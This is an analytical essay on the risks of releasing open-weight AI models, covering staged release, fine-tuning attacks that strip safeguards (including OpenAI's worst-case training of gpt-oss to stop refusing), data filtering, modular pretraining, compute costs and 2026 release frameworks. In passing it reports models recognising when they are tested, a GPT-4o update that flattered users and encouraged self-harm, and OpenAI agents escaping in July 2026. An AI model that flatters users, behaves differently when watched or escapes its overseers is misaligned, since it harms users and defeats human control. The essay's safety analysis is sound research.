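The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), shows why attention had moved. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with advisers from over 30 countries. It reports that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also cites analyses by AI companies that found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks.

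The evidence of danger is stronger for hacking than for biology. People have used AI to break into computers, and did so much more in the autumn of 2026. The concern about biology rests on companies being unable to rule out a danger, which is weaker evidence than finding one. But a pandemic could kill millions of people, so it would be foolish to wait for evidence as good as the evidence on hacking.

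Researchers still worry about disinformation. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human writing, and Tse and colleagues include large-scale manipulation among the harms for which developers should set absolute limits. But matching human writing is a modest result, because a government that already employs writers would save money by using AI but wouldn't necessarily persuade more people.

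Faked content has done its clearest harm to individuals, through scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common they are. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Participants in the 2019 debate focused mostly on text and public opinion and largely missed these harms. Hugh Zhang expected deceptive technologies to lose most of their power once the public knew about them. That may be true of forged news stories, but a girl suffers when classmates share a fake sexual image of her, even if they all know it is fake.

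### What a gradual release can reveal

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it assumed that harm would appear early enough for it to stop the later releases. This works only if people's use of the early versions shows how they would use the later ones, and if the developer can delay the final release until it has that evidence.

GPT-2 came fairly close to meeting both conditions. Its four versions differed mainly in how well they wrote, and OpenAI had no customers waiting for the largest. But the releases were only about three months apart, and OpenAI noted that building new tools into a working criminal operation is slow, so a spammer who started work on the May version might not have finished by the next release in August.

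Models' hacking ability has since grown in jumps, so developers learn little about the next model by watching people use one model. Watching is even less informative about biological weapons, because the harm is rare and enormous. If releasing a model would cause one disaster every ten years on average, there would still be about a 97.5% chance of no disaster in the first three months. A harmless model would also cause none in that time, so the developer would learn almost nothing from three months without a disaster.

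Developers of open-weight models now usually offer a model through an online service before publishing its weights. This shows them how people use the model with its safeguards on, but not what people will do once they can alter it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting early users fine-tune the model through the developer's interface, with few restrictions on their data, so that the developer can see more realistic misuse. This is sensible, but anyone planning serious misuse could wait until the weights are published.

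Researchers have proposed other steps between a closed service and a full release. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has approved. Current methods for this can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues found no mention of a staged release in the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025.

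The developer of a closed model can reverse the last step if it turns out to be a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have recalled the copies of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by that autumn.

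### Safeguards that other people can remove

Alexander and Krakovna both stressed thorough testing, but neither said much about outsiders modifying an AI after it had passed its tests.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards. Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but Casper and colleagues found that the best of them lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make the work laborious. Tse and colleagues point out that people also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless examples. Only one person needs to succeed in removing the safeguards, because that person can publish the altered copy.

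A model's good behaviour at release is therefore weak evidence that publishing it is safe. The developer needs either to know how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards or to have a model that never learned the dangerous material.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers trained the larger model for misuse. They assumed an attacker who had good training software, expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

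They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges like those security students solve in competitions.

They then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

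| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts seldom write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |

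The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with a browser.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It remained worse than o3, and none of the models broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security.

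According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them.

The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same training. But it may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers will also be able to use training methods invented years after the release.

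The reassuring result about o3's level of ability could not hold for long either. Three weeks before the release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as having High capability in biology. If open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, as Casper and colleagues reported, they would reach that level between about January and July 2026.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones but only partly addressed the other, which was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. In 2019, OpenAI had not said what finding would stop the release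 of GPT-2. Six years later its tests were far better, but outsiders still couldn't tell what result would have stopped the release of gpt-oss.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed its account before publication and asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions didn't change. Its task did not include judging whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

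Despite these faults, OpenAI did more than its competitors reported doing. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten model families, and only the documentation for gpt-oss described tests of what the model could do after an attacker modified it.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models with much less that people could misuse. The researchers came mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, the group that Connor Leahy co-founded. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design, on different selections of text.

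A simple program searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology. Any document with two or more of these terms went to a small AI model, which checked whether the text was really about that subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8% of the total. They preferred losing some harmless biology to letting dangerous material through.

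The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks.

That is a large attack by the standards of safety research, but it amounts to only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens each model was originally trained on. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, acknowledge that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's main difficulty might be collecting the right texts, and nobody knows how hard that is.

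A filtered model can also use dangerous information that it is given, for instance in a document from a search tool. Another type of safeguard reduced this problem, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence in the study. A model's lack of knowledge may still offer some protection. Human experts are better than novices at finding the right paper and recognising what matters in it. The same may be true of models, though Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

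These models had limited knowledge to begin with. The researchers aimed for an unfiltered model that would get about half the questions right on the main test, which had four options per question, so guessing would get a quarter. It is harder to be confident that filtering would work for a model hundreds of times larger that can infer some of what was left out of its training data.

OpenAI's own attempt at filtering shows that the results depend on how the filtering is done. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, but it did about as well. After the cuts, gpt-oss's training data still included a lot of virology.

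Filtering also works much better for biology than for hacking. A company can leave most papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still sell a good programming assistant, but it has to keep material on software flaws, because programmers want help finding and repairing them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in such cases. Filtering looks like the most durable safeguard, and it is useful against the biological attacks that Amodei warned about, but so far it has been of little use against hacking, which dominated the dispute in 2026.

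### Models with removable parts

Filtering virology papers out of the training data removes that knowledge from the model for every user, including scientists who work on vaccines. A developer could train one model with the papers and another without them, but each extra model would require another expensive training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. This is the research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned in his statement on open weights. The method adds small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns only some of the time. When it trains on ordinary text, the shared part always learns. Virology knowledge gradually collects in its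 own module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. A vetted laboratory could still use the complete version through the developer's service.

The researchers measure success by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept and scored 0.61 on a removed topic. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 and 0.65. Much of predicting a children's story depends only on general English, so a model can score 0.61 even on a topic that was removed.

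The team then built models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The method again came close to matching filtering, and the removed subjects were harder to recover in larger models. It had a clear advantage when half the training documents had no subject labels, which matters because nobody can accurately label trillions of words. In that case, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85, where lower is better.

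But the evidence is still thin. To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues did. The largest model Roland and colleagues tested had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help anyone do something dangerous. They also don't know how the later stages of training would affect the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not used the method in any of the models it sells and isn't sure it ever will.

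If it worked at full size, developers could publish most of a model's abilities and withhold a few, somewhat as Krakovna suggested dividing code in 2016.

### The price of running a model

Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, argued in 2016 that the hardware needed to run powerful AI would limit its misuse, whereas Alexander's scenario had assumed that Dr. Amoral had a supercomputer.

Lambert's estimate that a Mythos-sized model needs about 100 chips and $10,000 a day gives Hibbard some support, because very few teenagers have that much money. But a criminal group that extorts large companies might have it, and the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could pay for at least 100 days.

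A high daily rate is also less of an obstacle if the job is short. At Lambert's price, an hour costs about $420. A group attacking thousands of companies would need the machines for weeks, but someone who wanted answers to a few dangerous questions might need them only for an afternoon.

Most people pay a company that already runs the model and spreads the cost over many customers, rather than renting a hundred chips themselves. By AISI's figures for its simulated network, an attacker could make over 200 long attempts with GLM-5.2, or about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, for the price of one day on Lambert's machines. These models are less capable than Mythos, but the comparison shows that the cost of hardware mainly stops people from running a large open-weight model in private and does little to stop them from using one through a company.

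Companies that rent out models and machines still have some control. They can check who their customers are and watch for attacks, as closed developers do. Tse and colleagues want them to do more of this work, since the original developer can't. These measures would not help with models small enough to run at home, and a given level of ability tends to need less hardware each year. OpenAI anticipated this in 2019, when it noted that Hugging Face had already got the smallest GPT-2 to run on an iPhone.

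Hibbard's point is strongest for the newest and largest models in the months after their release. Tse and colleagues agree that the cost of running and altering frontier models concentrates the risk among well-funded groups. But they add that such a group can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, so others don't have to pay for the most expensive step.

### What the 2026 proposals ask of developers

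The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, is the most detailed attempt to turn these lessons into rules for open-weight developers. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a skilled, well-funded attacker could turn it into, and let auditors examine its weights and internal workings. They should also compare the model with the tools people already have, and retest it after any important change to its training, tools or release plan.

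A developer would then put the model into one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. It might offer the model through its own service, or give the weights only to approved researchers.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

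The limits for an open model should be stricter than for a closed one, because an ability that is acceptable with filters and monitoring may be too dangerous without them. The limits should also depend on how well society can defend itself. If companies that make DNA to order had to check every sequence for dangerous viruses, a model with extensive knowledge of virology would be safer to publish than it is now.

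This is a clear improvement on asking whether a model refuses bad requests, but the framework leaves the hardest decision to the developer's "holistic judgment". OpenAI used almost the same words to METR when it explained why it had no published criteria. Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 appears in the framework as an example of choosing release channels carefully. Z.ai let security partners test the model first, but the published version's safeguards were still easy to bypass. By the framework's reasoning, releasing GLM-5.3 was acceptable only if the model was acceptable without safeguards.

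In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang (2026) asks developers to write down which attackers they are worried about before they start testing, including the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and patience. A developer that describes the attacker only after seeing the results can always choose one too weak to succeed. Medical researchers commit to a plan of analysis in advance for similar reasons.

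The gpt-oss tests show why the description of the attacker matters. METR noted that OpenAI did not consider a scenario in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Someone with bad intentions could then download the start-up's version, even though the start-up meant no harm.

Amodei wants governments to require tests before release, and Anthropic accepts in its statement that this would work only if it applied worldwide, including in China. But Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that present tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust.

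Tse and colleagues leave out the danger of losing human control over AI because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and they promise to add it if the evidence changes. In 2015 and 2016, this danger was the main reason Alexander and Krakovna gave for not publishing. Tse and colleagues may be right that a closed developer is currently as likely as anyone to lose control of a model. But when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, the company could investigate them and pause its training, which no one could do for every copy of a model already downloaded.
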